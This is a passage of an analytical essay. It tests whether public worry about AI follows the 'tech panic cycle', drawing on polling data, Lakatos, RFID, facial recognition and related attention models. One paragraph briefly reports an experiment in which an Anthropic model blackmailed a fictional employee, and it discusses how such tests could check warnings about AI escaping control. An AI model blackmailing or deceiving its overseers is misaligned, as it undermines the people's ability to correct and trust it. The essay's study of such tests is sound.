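They may have been talking about different things. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports YouGov polls in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026. Lawmakers can lose their enthusiasm for regulation while the public grows more hostile. Weiss-Blatt was still writing about panic in April 2026, when she complained in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, her review of a documentary, that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". This doesn't contradict her earlier claim, since the model predicts that campaigners will carry on after everyone else has calmed down. But a film in cinemas suggests that the subject is still getting public attention.

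ITIF seems never to have announced that the peak has passed. In February 2026, its president, Robert Atkinson (2026), still applied the "tech panic cycle" to AI in *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* He wrote that inflated expectations of a technology used to be about its benefits but were now mostly about how bad things would get. He didn't say which stage of the panic cycle AI had reached, but he thought it was moving from inflated expectations into the trough of disillusionment on Gartner's hype curve. ITIF, in its notice of the article, called the recent gloom "a predictable adjustment phase".

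Atkinson also listed many false messages with which he said the public is "regularly bombarded", among them that AI kills jobs, raises electricity prices, steals artists' work and is leading to economic collapse. The list doesn't include human extinction or loss of control over AI, although the open letter and Yudkowsky's reply to it had been two of Grady and Castro's main signs that hysteria was approaching. So the cycle's name was now being applied to different fears.

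He added that the pattern is especially strong now because American culture has turned against technology and business. This could explain why fear of AI has lasted, but it also implies that this time is different. If the culture has changed that much, how people reacted to jazz records is a weaker guide to how they react to AI.

### What Duhem and Lakatos would allow

A defender of the panic cycle can reply, largely correctly, that every theory has clauses like these. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of physics. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The panic cycle's predictions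 assume that polls measure fear and that no real disaster has interrupted the usual course of events. If worry doesn't fall, one of those assumptions could be wrong.

Saving a theory in this way can be reasonable. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle looked there in 1846 and found Neptune within about one degree of the calculated position. Le Verrier later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

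The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this difference into a rule in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He described a theory as a hard core surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists may alter to protect the core. An alteration is progressive if it predicts something new, and better still if the prediction comes true. It is degenerating if it only rescues the theory from a result already known. Lakatos also thought that people may reasonably keep a theory that is doing badly, because some theories recover. On this view, defenders of the panic cycle don't have to drop it as soon as a forecast fails, but they do have to say what they expect next.

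Some of the cycle's clauses could pass this test, though the one about exceptions yields no new prediction. A defender who says that AI's cycle is slow could state the new pace, for example that worry will fall by 10 points within three years of most adults using AI every week. If they say that agents have started a new cycle, fear of ordinary chatbots should keep falling while fear of agents rises, and one survey could ask about both. Yglesias's distinction between data centers and AI has already had some success of this kind. If people object to data centers for local reasons, opposition to them can climb without any change in views of AI, and the Annenberg survey found this several months after he wrote. The result doesn't help the panic cycle much, because views of AI hadn't improved either.

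A more modest defence leaves out stages and dates. Sean Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, writes only that fears of technology destroying jobs are "usually misplaced". He points out that most people worked on farms a century and a half ago, and that machines took over most of that work without causing widespread unemployment. A loose regularity like this can be useful. A doctor who knows that most coughs clear up by themselves can sensibly tell a patient not to worry, even without knowing when the cough will stop.

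But the doctor's advice is based on many patients, including some who got worse, and it usually includes when to return. ITIF's two reports are based on six case studies that their authors picked, with no count of the fears that lasted or proved right. A defender who says only that the cycle "usually" holds also accepts that there are exceptions, and so can't dismiss the question of whether AI is one. A loose pattern is a fair reason to distrust the most lurid headlines, but it isn't enough to justify a pause of unknown length in lawmaking. Grady and Castro want lawmakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the final stage, which requires someone to know when that stage has begun. Going by their own cases, lawmakers might have to wait until 2047 or later.

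### The same charge against warnings about AI

Critics of AI safety concern often say that its claims can't be proved wrong either, and sometimes they are right. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has put the probability of doom at 80%, according to Techdirt, which gives no deadline, so no number of safe years would count against him. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said he didn't expect humanity to survive this century. That prediction has a deadline, but nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true, and it couldn't be proved wrong until 2101.

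Some forecasts about AI have been specific enough to be proved wrong. Grady and Castro mock Yudkowsky for predicting that superhuman AI would arrive by 2021. They add that he expected it to end humanity, but he made the forecast in 1996, when he was a teenager and looked forward to superhuman AI. The forecast was wrong, but its date made it falsifiable, unlike the undated version of the panic cycle.

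Weiss-Blatt complains that the threshold for considering an AI model dangerous keeps moving. Techdirt quotes an investor who said the limit is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Developers often measure a model's training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The Center for AI Safety once proposed banning publicly downloadable models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already exceeded. Other groups later set their limits at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher.

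This complaint is only partly fair, because a legal limit is usually a precaution, not a forecast that everything above it will be deadly. A sensible regulator would raise the limit after models turned out to be harmless. The complaint applies better to Stop AI, a small protest group in California. According to Weiss-Blatt, the group originally claimed on its website that any model above 10²³ operations risked doom. It later dropped this claim and then called for a permanent ban above 10²⁵. If it raised the line without explaining what it had got wrong, the change was a rescue by Lakatos's standard.

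The remedy is the same as for the panic cycle. People who think that advanced AI could escape human control can say what they expect to see well before any catastrophe, such as AI models that deceive or threaten the people in charge of them. Some experiments look for this behaviour. In one, a model made by Anthropic blackmailed a fictional employee, and an interviewee in the documentary says that it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. If so, the experiment shows that a model can behave this way but is little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use. A stronger test would specify in advance which situations to use and how low a rate of bad behaviour would count against the warning.

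## How the cycle and similar models did on earlier cases

### RFID, a fear that did fade

Castro and McQuinn presented RFID as a technology that had been through the whole cycle. An RFID tag responds to a reader's radio signal by sending a number, which can identify a single shirt, not just its style. In 2003 Walmart announced that its top 100 suppliers would have to tag pallets and cases starting in January 2005, and some articles predicted the end of the bar code.

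A consumer group called CASPIAN, which had begun by protesting against supermarket loyalty cards without much success, raised the alarm about RFID. According to Jordan Frith, in *Radio-Frequency Identification*, the group's protests in 2003 ended a trial by the clothing company Benetton. Walmart also gave up a "smart shelf" it had piloted in a Massachusetts store, which photographed anyone who took an item from it. Protests against Tesco and Levi's followed in 2005 and 2006. At least four states (California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wisconsin) made it illegal to force anyone to have a chip implanted. Other campaigns failed. In 2004, 39 privacy groups signed an open letter against RFID in passports, but governments went ahead.

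RFID Journal's *Searching for Meaning in Google's RFID Statistics* (2015) reports that Google searches for "RFID" peaked in 2005 and had dropped to about a fifth of that level by June 2015. Frith puts the peak around 2007. On either date, attention fell by much more than half, the minimum fall needed to pass the test for attention to AI in December 2026. Frith also found no major scandal over RFID in shops in the previous ten years. So the cycle is right about both the rise and fall of attention and the absence of a catastrophe.

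The search figures overstate how far fear fell, though, because people look up a technology for many reasons. Many in 2005 were presumably suppliers who wanted to know what Walmart was asking for. While searches roughly halved after 2008, visits to RFID Journal from Google rose 36%, from an average of 47,368 a month in 2009 to 64,631 in 2015. The journal inferred that casual interest had declined while more people were serious about using the tags.

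ITIF didn't notice the decline while it was happening. Its *RFID Readily Forced Information Distortion* (2013) complained that campaigners had been making such claims for over a decade and that the media and policymakers still took them seriously. It asked when the public and the media would call them dishonest, and answered "probably, never". By then, searches had been falling for at least six years. Two years later, ITIF used RFID as an example of a fear that people had outgrown.

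### Can familiarity explain it?

In the panic cycle, fear falls because people use the technology and nothing terrible happens. The timing for RFID doesn't fit this explanation well, because the fear faded before shoppers could have got used to tagged goods. Frith points out that the protests and searches peaked when shops had hardly any tags, and died down long before tags became common. Tagging of individual goods on the scale that provoked the boycotts was only starting when he wrote.

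A defender could answer that people got used to RFID in other forms, such as toll passes, contactless travel cards and pet microchips. ITIF's *RFID—The Technology Is Real, the Threat Is Not* (2009) made a similar argument, saying that privacy advocates had once objected to things everyone now used, such as toll passes and bar codes. This familiarity may have helped a little, but CASPIAN's main fear was that shops would use tags to track their customers, and people get little experience of that from using a toll pass.

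RFID Journal suggested that searches had fallen because more people knew what "RFID" meant and no longer had to look it up. This kind of familiarity could explain the whole drop even if no one felt safer.

Frith suggests two other explanations. RFID tags may have come to seem quaint beside the data that companies collect from phones, browsers and credit cards, and the protests may have frightened companies into protecting privacy better. RFID Journal's *Addressing Fears About RFID* describes such precautions. Most clothing makers put the tag in a label or packaging that the customer takes off, and retailers didn't link tag numbers to individual customers, to avoid appearing to track them.

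The simplest explanation for why fear of the tags faded may be that for some years there was less to fear, because the tags often worked less well than companies had hoped and protests had stopped some of the trials. Google Glass raises the same difficulty, since fear of a product will probably fade once nobody is selling it.

The RFID case is poor evidence that experience calms people, but it doesn't refute the idea, because nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. RFID also came with several of the new laws that ITIF would rather governments put off.

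### What happened to the technologies placed in 2015

Attention to RFID had finished declining, or nearly finished, before Castro and McQuinn published, so their placements of newer technologies are a better test. They put facial recognition and behavioural advertising (advertising targeted by what people do online) near the top of the curve, and wearable devices, drones and the internet of things still climbing. The curve also included connected cars, according to Thierer's post on the Technology Liberation Front.

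Castro and McQuinn gave no dates here either. If "near the top" is read as generously as "near" was for generative AI, fear of facial recognition should have peaked by about September 2016.

Policy activity kept growing for years after that. ITIF's *Connecticut's Facial Recognition Bill* (May 2016) discussed a state bill on the technology. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and Oakland and Boston soon did the same. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. In June of that year, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell theirs to American police, though Amazon at first promised this for only a year. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. An EU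 ban on live facial recognition by police in public places took effect in February 2025, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people.

Familiarity doesn't seem to have prevented any of this. In 2017 Apple began selling a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face, and the bans began two years later. People may well be comfortable with one use of a technology and not with another. The fear of police use also had some basis, since Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match.

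Some of the later evidence fits the panic cycle better. New Orleans and Virginia both loosened their restrictions on police use of facial recognition in 2022. In a Pew survey published that year, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of the technology would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad, which does not suggest hysteria. But without answers to the same question from 2015, we can't tell whether worry had fallen from a peak or had never been high. The placement therefore fails on policy activity and can't be scored on worry.

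Behavioural advertising also looks misplaced on the same measure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and California passed its own privacy law a month later, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

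Forecasts for technologies about which concern was still rising are harder to score, because they predicted that concern would rise further and then fall, without saying when. Fitness trackers and smart watches have done roughly what Castro and McQuinn expected. About one American in five wore one by 2019, without much public alarm. Glasses with cameras went out of fashion with Google Glass but then came back. In 2024 two Harvard students linked a pair made by Meta to a face-search service and used them to identify strangers. A defender of the cycle could call the reaction a micropanic.

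Drones caused a scare in December 2024, when people in New Jersey and nearby states reported seeing thousands of them at night. Federal agencies said the sightings were a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Much of the fear, though, was about security rather than privacy, which was the subject of the 2015 model.

ITIF also forecast in 2016 that worry about insurers' monitoring devices in connected cars would decline. Nobody seems to have repeated Pew's question, so the forecast can't be checked directly. But regulators, at least, were still concerned in January 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission moved to bar General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. Some of that data had reached insurers.

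### Choosing cases after the fear has gone

A more basic problem with RFID and the other five historical cases is that Castro, McQuinn and Grady looked for panics that were over, and such panics have by definition faded.

The way cases are chosen affects how much evidence they provide. Suppose that 90% of technology fears fade under one theory and only 50% under another. If someone picked six fears at random, the probability that all six had faded would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%, under the first theory and 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, under the second. Finding that all six had faded would then be strong evidence for the first theory, with a likelihood ratio of about 34. But if someone looks only for fears that faded, all six will have faded under either theory. The ratio is then 1, so the six cases provide no evidence about how often fears fade.

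ITIF wasn't a neutral judge of these cases either. It had dismissed the threat from RFID in the title of a 2009 article, six years before using the technology as a case study.

Thierer's older list of panics was less tidy because some hadn't ended. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Techno Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), Thierer, a critic of such panics, named eight since the 1980s, including those over music lyrics, violent video games and browser cookies. He marked two, cyberwar and online tracking, as still going on. Four years later, Castro and McQuinn still placed the panic over behavioural advertising near its peak.

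One proposed remedy is a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. Its proposer, who takes the danger from AI seriously, was tired of hearing that such claims are always wrong and suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers to compile one. The dataset would record whether each fear came true, whether people building the technology shared it, and whether the argument for it could have survived scrutiny at the time. Fears about nuclear weapons would score high on the last two criteria.

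The dataset would also include embarrassing cases. Around 2005, one group expected molecular nanotechnology within about ten years and called for severe international controls. This technology would use machines to build things atom by atom, and some people feared that the machines would copy themselves out of control and turn the world into "grey goo". The engineering turned out to be far too difficult. Some of the people who took the idea seriously now warn about AI.

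In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They judged that only four were clear cases of regulators acting against a risk that didn't exist. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions or alarms that had never led to regulation. Checking each case can therefore greatly shorten a list of supposed false alarms. But they counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it, so the other 84 warnings weren't necessarily right. The cases also concern health and the environment more than machines.

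Three well-known examples would never have made it into a collection of outgrown fears:

- **Leaded petrol.** In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the lead additive, newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City banned the fuel. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibition in 1926, sales resumed, and the public largely forgot about it. Later research showed that lead from exhaust was harming children's brains, and the United States completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996.
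- **CFCs.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987.
- **Genetically modified food.** Americans have been eating it since the 1990s. Pew nevertheless found that the share who thought it worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Most scientists think the approved products are safe, so this fear may be mistaken, but more than twenty years of experience had not ended it.

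The case of leaded petrol is especially awkward for the panic cycle, because for about forty years it looked like a perfect example.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Political scientists have studied a similar model for much longer. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how the American public becomes concerned about a domestic problem and then loses interest. He thought the five stages of this "issue-attention cycle" could vary in length but almost always came in the same order.

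In the first, pre-problem stage, the problem exists and alarms some experts, but it gets little public attention. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, often because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars. Interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets less attention, though interest occasionally returns.

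Downs's cycle would look much like the panic cycle on a chart, but attention falls for nearly the opposite reason. In Castro and McQuinn's account, people relax because the danger turned out to be small. In Downs's, the problem is "still largely unresolved", and people look away because they feel discouraged, threatened or bored, or because a fresher problem has come along. A fall in attention to AI would fit both models equally well, so we couldn't use it to decide which was right. Surveys could help, because people who had relaxed should say that they worry less, while people who were merely bored might say that they worry as much as ever but seldom think about it.

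Unlike Grady and Castro, Downs also said when to expect no cycle. Problems that go through the cycle generally have three features. Most people don't suffer from them directly, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. His example was riots, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night. The first two features fit AI safety concern fairly well. The third doesn't yet, so on Downs's account attention to AI could last as long as the technology keeps producing dramatic news.

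### What happened to government activity after a peak

Downs based his model on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it with records. Peters and Hogwood used the official manual of the US government to list all 2,071 changes in the structure of federal agencies between March 1933 and July 1982. They coded each one as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another) or a termination, and sorted them by policy area and decade.

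Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade, but this is a weak result by itself, since one of the five decades has to be the busiest unless two tie. The size of the peak is more informative. An even spread would put 20% of an area's changes in each decade, while the actual share in the busiest decade ranged from 29% (natural resources) to 67% (the environment). Natural resources fits a single-peaked curve badly, with 26% of its changes in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s. Public works fits well, with 53% in the 1930s, 3% in the 1960s and none in the 1970s.

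Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention afterwards than before its discovery. Peters and Hogwood found that, in five policy areas, activity after the peak decade was on average 66% higher than before it. They concluded that the cycle is lopsided, because activity declines from its peak but doesn't return to its old level.

Their table suggests a somewhat less tidy pattern. The first and last "decades" cover about 7 and 12½ years, so yearly rates make a fairer comparison. These are the rates for the five areas whose total activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

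| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | At the peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Activity stayed above its old level in three areas and dropped below it in housing and transportation. Peters and Hogwood's own five areas leave out housing and include education, although activity in education peaked in the 1970s and so there is no later decade to compare with the peak. The 66% therefore depends a good deal on which areas are averaged.

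These figures partly support the panic cycle. Activity fell by more than 40% from its peak in all five areas, so a forecast that lawmakers' interest would subside would usually have been right if it allowed a decade or more. But governments often remained more active than they had been before the alarm, which fits Downs's model better than the panic cycle's "Moving On" stage. Part of the later work was maintenance. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, as officials reorganised what the New Deal had created.

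Peters and Hogwood also compared their counts with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four more. It peaked earlier only in social welfare. A record year for AI laws could therefore come after public attention has peaked.

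They also warned that a problem driven by outside events won't follow the cycle in the ordinary way. The Second World War, they wrote, "could not be expected to fade away" just because people had grown tired of it. If an AI system caused a disaster, concern would probably depend much more on the disaster than on any natural cycle of public attention.

### How often technologies complete Gartner's hype cycle

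Castro and McQuinn modelled their curve on Gartner's hype cycle, which has had far more scrutiny. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of its "proclaimed capacity to forecast technological development". The hype cycle's record is a reason to be cautious about the panic cycle, because it shows how misleading a familiar curve can be.

In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps only a fifth went through the full cycle of excitement, disappointment and then wide use. Many others succeeded without a slump. Of those that fell into the "trough of disillusionment", about six in ten never recovered.

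Gartner's yearly placements of technologies on its hype cycle also have a weak record. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a review by the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, concludes that two decades of predictions have held up "not that well". Castro and McQuinn's placement of facial recognition arguably hasn't held up well either, and they had no better method for locating a technology on the curve.

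*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five of Gartner's stages before the public widely accepted them. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of a fifth. The choice of technologies could explain some of the gap, because a sample with few failures, or few quick successes, will contain more complete cycles. The definition of a stage could explain more of it, because almost any uneven curve has a peak and a trough if they are defined loosely enough.

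The hype cycle describes hype rather than fear, so none of this refutes the panic cycle. But people used the hype cycle for almost thirty years before The Economist estimated that a fifth of technologies complete it. There is no such estimate for the panic cycle, so Grady and Castro had little basis for calling its trajectory "predictable".

### Orben and the next technology

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), describes a cycle that resembles ITIF's in its history but differs in its mechanism. It has four stages. First, society becomes worried about a new technology, usually for the sake of children. Second, politicians gain credit by sharing the worry but leave it to scientists to find the answer. Third, the scientists start again from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Fourth, their results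 come too late to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology.

Orben writes that research did not calm society's concerns in any of her cases, from radio to social media, and that the concerns simply moved to the next technology. Early studies of television found that it didn't make children more aggressive, yet a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* still told professionals not to play down television's effects merely because solid research was missing.

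Her account of radio is also relevant to whether people worry less about a technology once they use it. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Yet in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. A defender of the panic cycle could reply that campaigners like Preston carry on however familiar a technology becomes. The panic cycle would still predict that her audience was shrinking by then, and one article isn't enough to tell whether it was.

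Orben's cases are as hand-picked as ITIF's, and she gives no dates for the next round, so her model would also need to be more specific before evidence could disprove it. But its implications for AI are different. The panic cycle implies that worry should fall most among new users of AI. If Orben is right, heavy use and reassuring studies won't make much difference, and worry about AI should last until people start worrying about another technology instead, then fall among users and non-users alike. Thierer counted a new panic every three to five years, which would put the next one roughly between late 2025 and late 2027, counting from ChatGPT's release.

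The two models also lead to different advice. Grady and Castro want lawmakers to wait until people have calmed down. Orben quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who wrote that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, society has built so much around it that control is "very difficult, expensive and slow". She concludes that policy on new technologies may always be partly a gamble, because waiting for good evidence can mean waiting too long.

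Orben's forecast could also fail for AI, because one kind of AI keeps being succeeded by another. Concern moved from radio to comic books and then to television, which are clearly different from one another. If concern moves from chatbots to AI agents, a poll that asks about "AI" will record no fall.

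## Whether worry and attention peaked and fell, 2022 to 2026

Americans grew much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, and they were just as worried in the summer of 2026. Worry that AI could wipe out humanity fell in 2024, as the panic cycle predicts, but came back in 2025.

Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys capture only one point in time, according to the statistics website Our World in Data. But Pew and the polling firm YouGov have each repeated one question often enough to test whether concern follows the cycle.

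### Worry about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% by early August 2023. It was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends on the readings from 2023 onwards.

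Grady and Castro were therefore right that worry was rising in the spring of 2023, and ITIF was roughly right that the peak was near. But they were wrong that worry would then fall. In the three years after the peak, the figure stayed within a two-point range, and sampling error alone could explain movements that small.

The people who became more concerned in 2023 came from both of the other groups. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were mostly excited fell from 15% to 10%. If familiarity calms people, some of this shift should have reversed by now. On balance, it had not reversed by June 2026, when 37% felt equally concerned and excited and 9% were mostly excited.

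Pew's question records only which feeling is stronger, so someone could become far more frightened of AI without changing their answer. It also covers every reason for concern, from lost jobs to extinction, so measuring concern about AI safety requires a separate question.

### Worry that AI will end the human race

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Less than two weeks later, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all.

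Some people objected that the poll had influenced respondents' answers, since an earlier question mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It left questions about a pause until afterwards, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46%. The word "concerned" is ambiguous, because it could mean that people think extinction is likely or only that it would be terrible. But this affects the level of worry more than the trend.

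Two more events that year kept the subject in the news. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Many people assumed at the time that the dispute was about safety.

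YouGov repeated its question on 20 November, in the middle of that crisis. Of the 1,989 adults surveyed, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …*, 2023). The 43% total was slightly lower than in April, so eight months of alarming news had not made people more worried about extinction. Worry may have jumped after the May statement and fallen back by November, but these polls would not show that.

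Concern then clearly fell. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults from 27 November to 3 December 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. Sampling error would not usually produce a seven-point drop in polls of this size. The next reading, in March 2025, was 37%, which makes a fluke even less likely.

By the end of June 2025 the figure was back at 43%, according to YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the six-point rise is barely statistically significant. But other answers moved in the same direction. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact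 each rose by five points.

These increases aren't independent evidence, because the same people answered all the questions. If YouGov drew a gloomier sample in June, every answer would have shifted together. But the June respondents weren't gloomier about everything, since only 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 48% in August 2024.

The rise seems to have continued, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that worry about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

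These two figures are nearly enough to test the claim for the whole country. If liberals are a quarter of American adults, conservatives a third, and moderates and everyone else the remaining five-twelfths, then liberals and conservatives contribute about 30 points to the national figure (a quarter of 61 plus a third of 44). For the national figure to be 38%, five points below the main peak, worry among everyone else would have to be about 19%. On the same assumptions, it was over 40% in 2023. It is hard to believe that worry fell that far among moderates and everyone else while liberals became far more worried.

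### Why the wording has to stay the same

Many other polls measured worry only once. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% of Americans said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Polls earlier that year asked similar questions. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and in May the figure was 71% in a poll that YouGov (2026) mentions. These polls all date from one year and worded their questions differently, so they show that worry was high in 2026 but not whether it had risen or fallen.

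Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from June 2025, but the two polls asked different questions, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much worry rose over those 15 months. Far more people will agree that something *could potentially threaten* us than that it *will end* us. When YouGov asked a mild version of the question in Britain at the end of 2025, whether AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75% were concerned.

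A change in question wording could just as easily produce a fall. Early in 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than had been concerned about AI in June 2025. Yet AI is a technology, so anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about a technology doing so. YouGov had found a similar pattern in April 2023, when 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause and 46% about extinction from AI. Naming a specific cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine.

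The table gives the two repeated questions and the AP-NORC reading.

| Question | Before May 2023 | Main peak | Around February 2025 | Latest | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (1–7 November 2021), 38% (12–18 December 2022) | 52% (31 July–6 August 2023) | 51% (12–18 August 2024), 50% (9–15 June 2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | 5,023 in 2025, 3,488 in 2026 |
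| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) | 36% (27 November–3 December 2024), 37% (March 2025) | 43% (27–30 June 2025); 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives (September 2026) | 20,810 in April 2023, 1,989 in November 2023, 1,110 in late 2024, 1,112 in June 2025 |
| Labow: AI is developing too quickly | – | – | – | 64% (24–28 September 2026) | 2,140 |

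### Groups that moved in opposite directions

Pew Research Center's national figure stayed flat despite two large changes in the underlying answers. The center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks those answers down by age.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
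| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has changed much as the panic cycle predicts. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023 and has fallen at every reading since, by 12 points in all. If the whole country had followed this pattern, the cycle would need only one more low reading to pass the December 2026 test. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026.

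The 50-to-64 group gives the cycle only limited support. There is a fair chance that one of four age groups would fit the cycle by chance alone, and each group's smaller sample makes its results less certain. But a change of 12 points over three successive readings is probably real, and a model with a single curve for "the public" can't explain why one generation calmed down while another became more alarmed.

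The cycle doesn't explain the political split either. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 they were 17 points apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. This may be partly because President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, so some people answer questions about AI as if they were about him. If so, the increase among liberals overstates how much their fear has grown.

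Labow found that the parties were less divided over what the government should do. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly (76% versus 54%), but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

### Jobs, data centres and privacy

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while general worry rose by only one point. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise in the share who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

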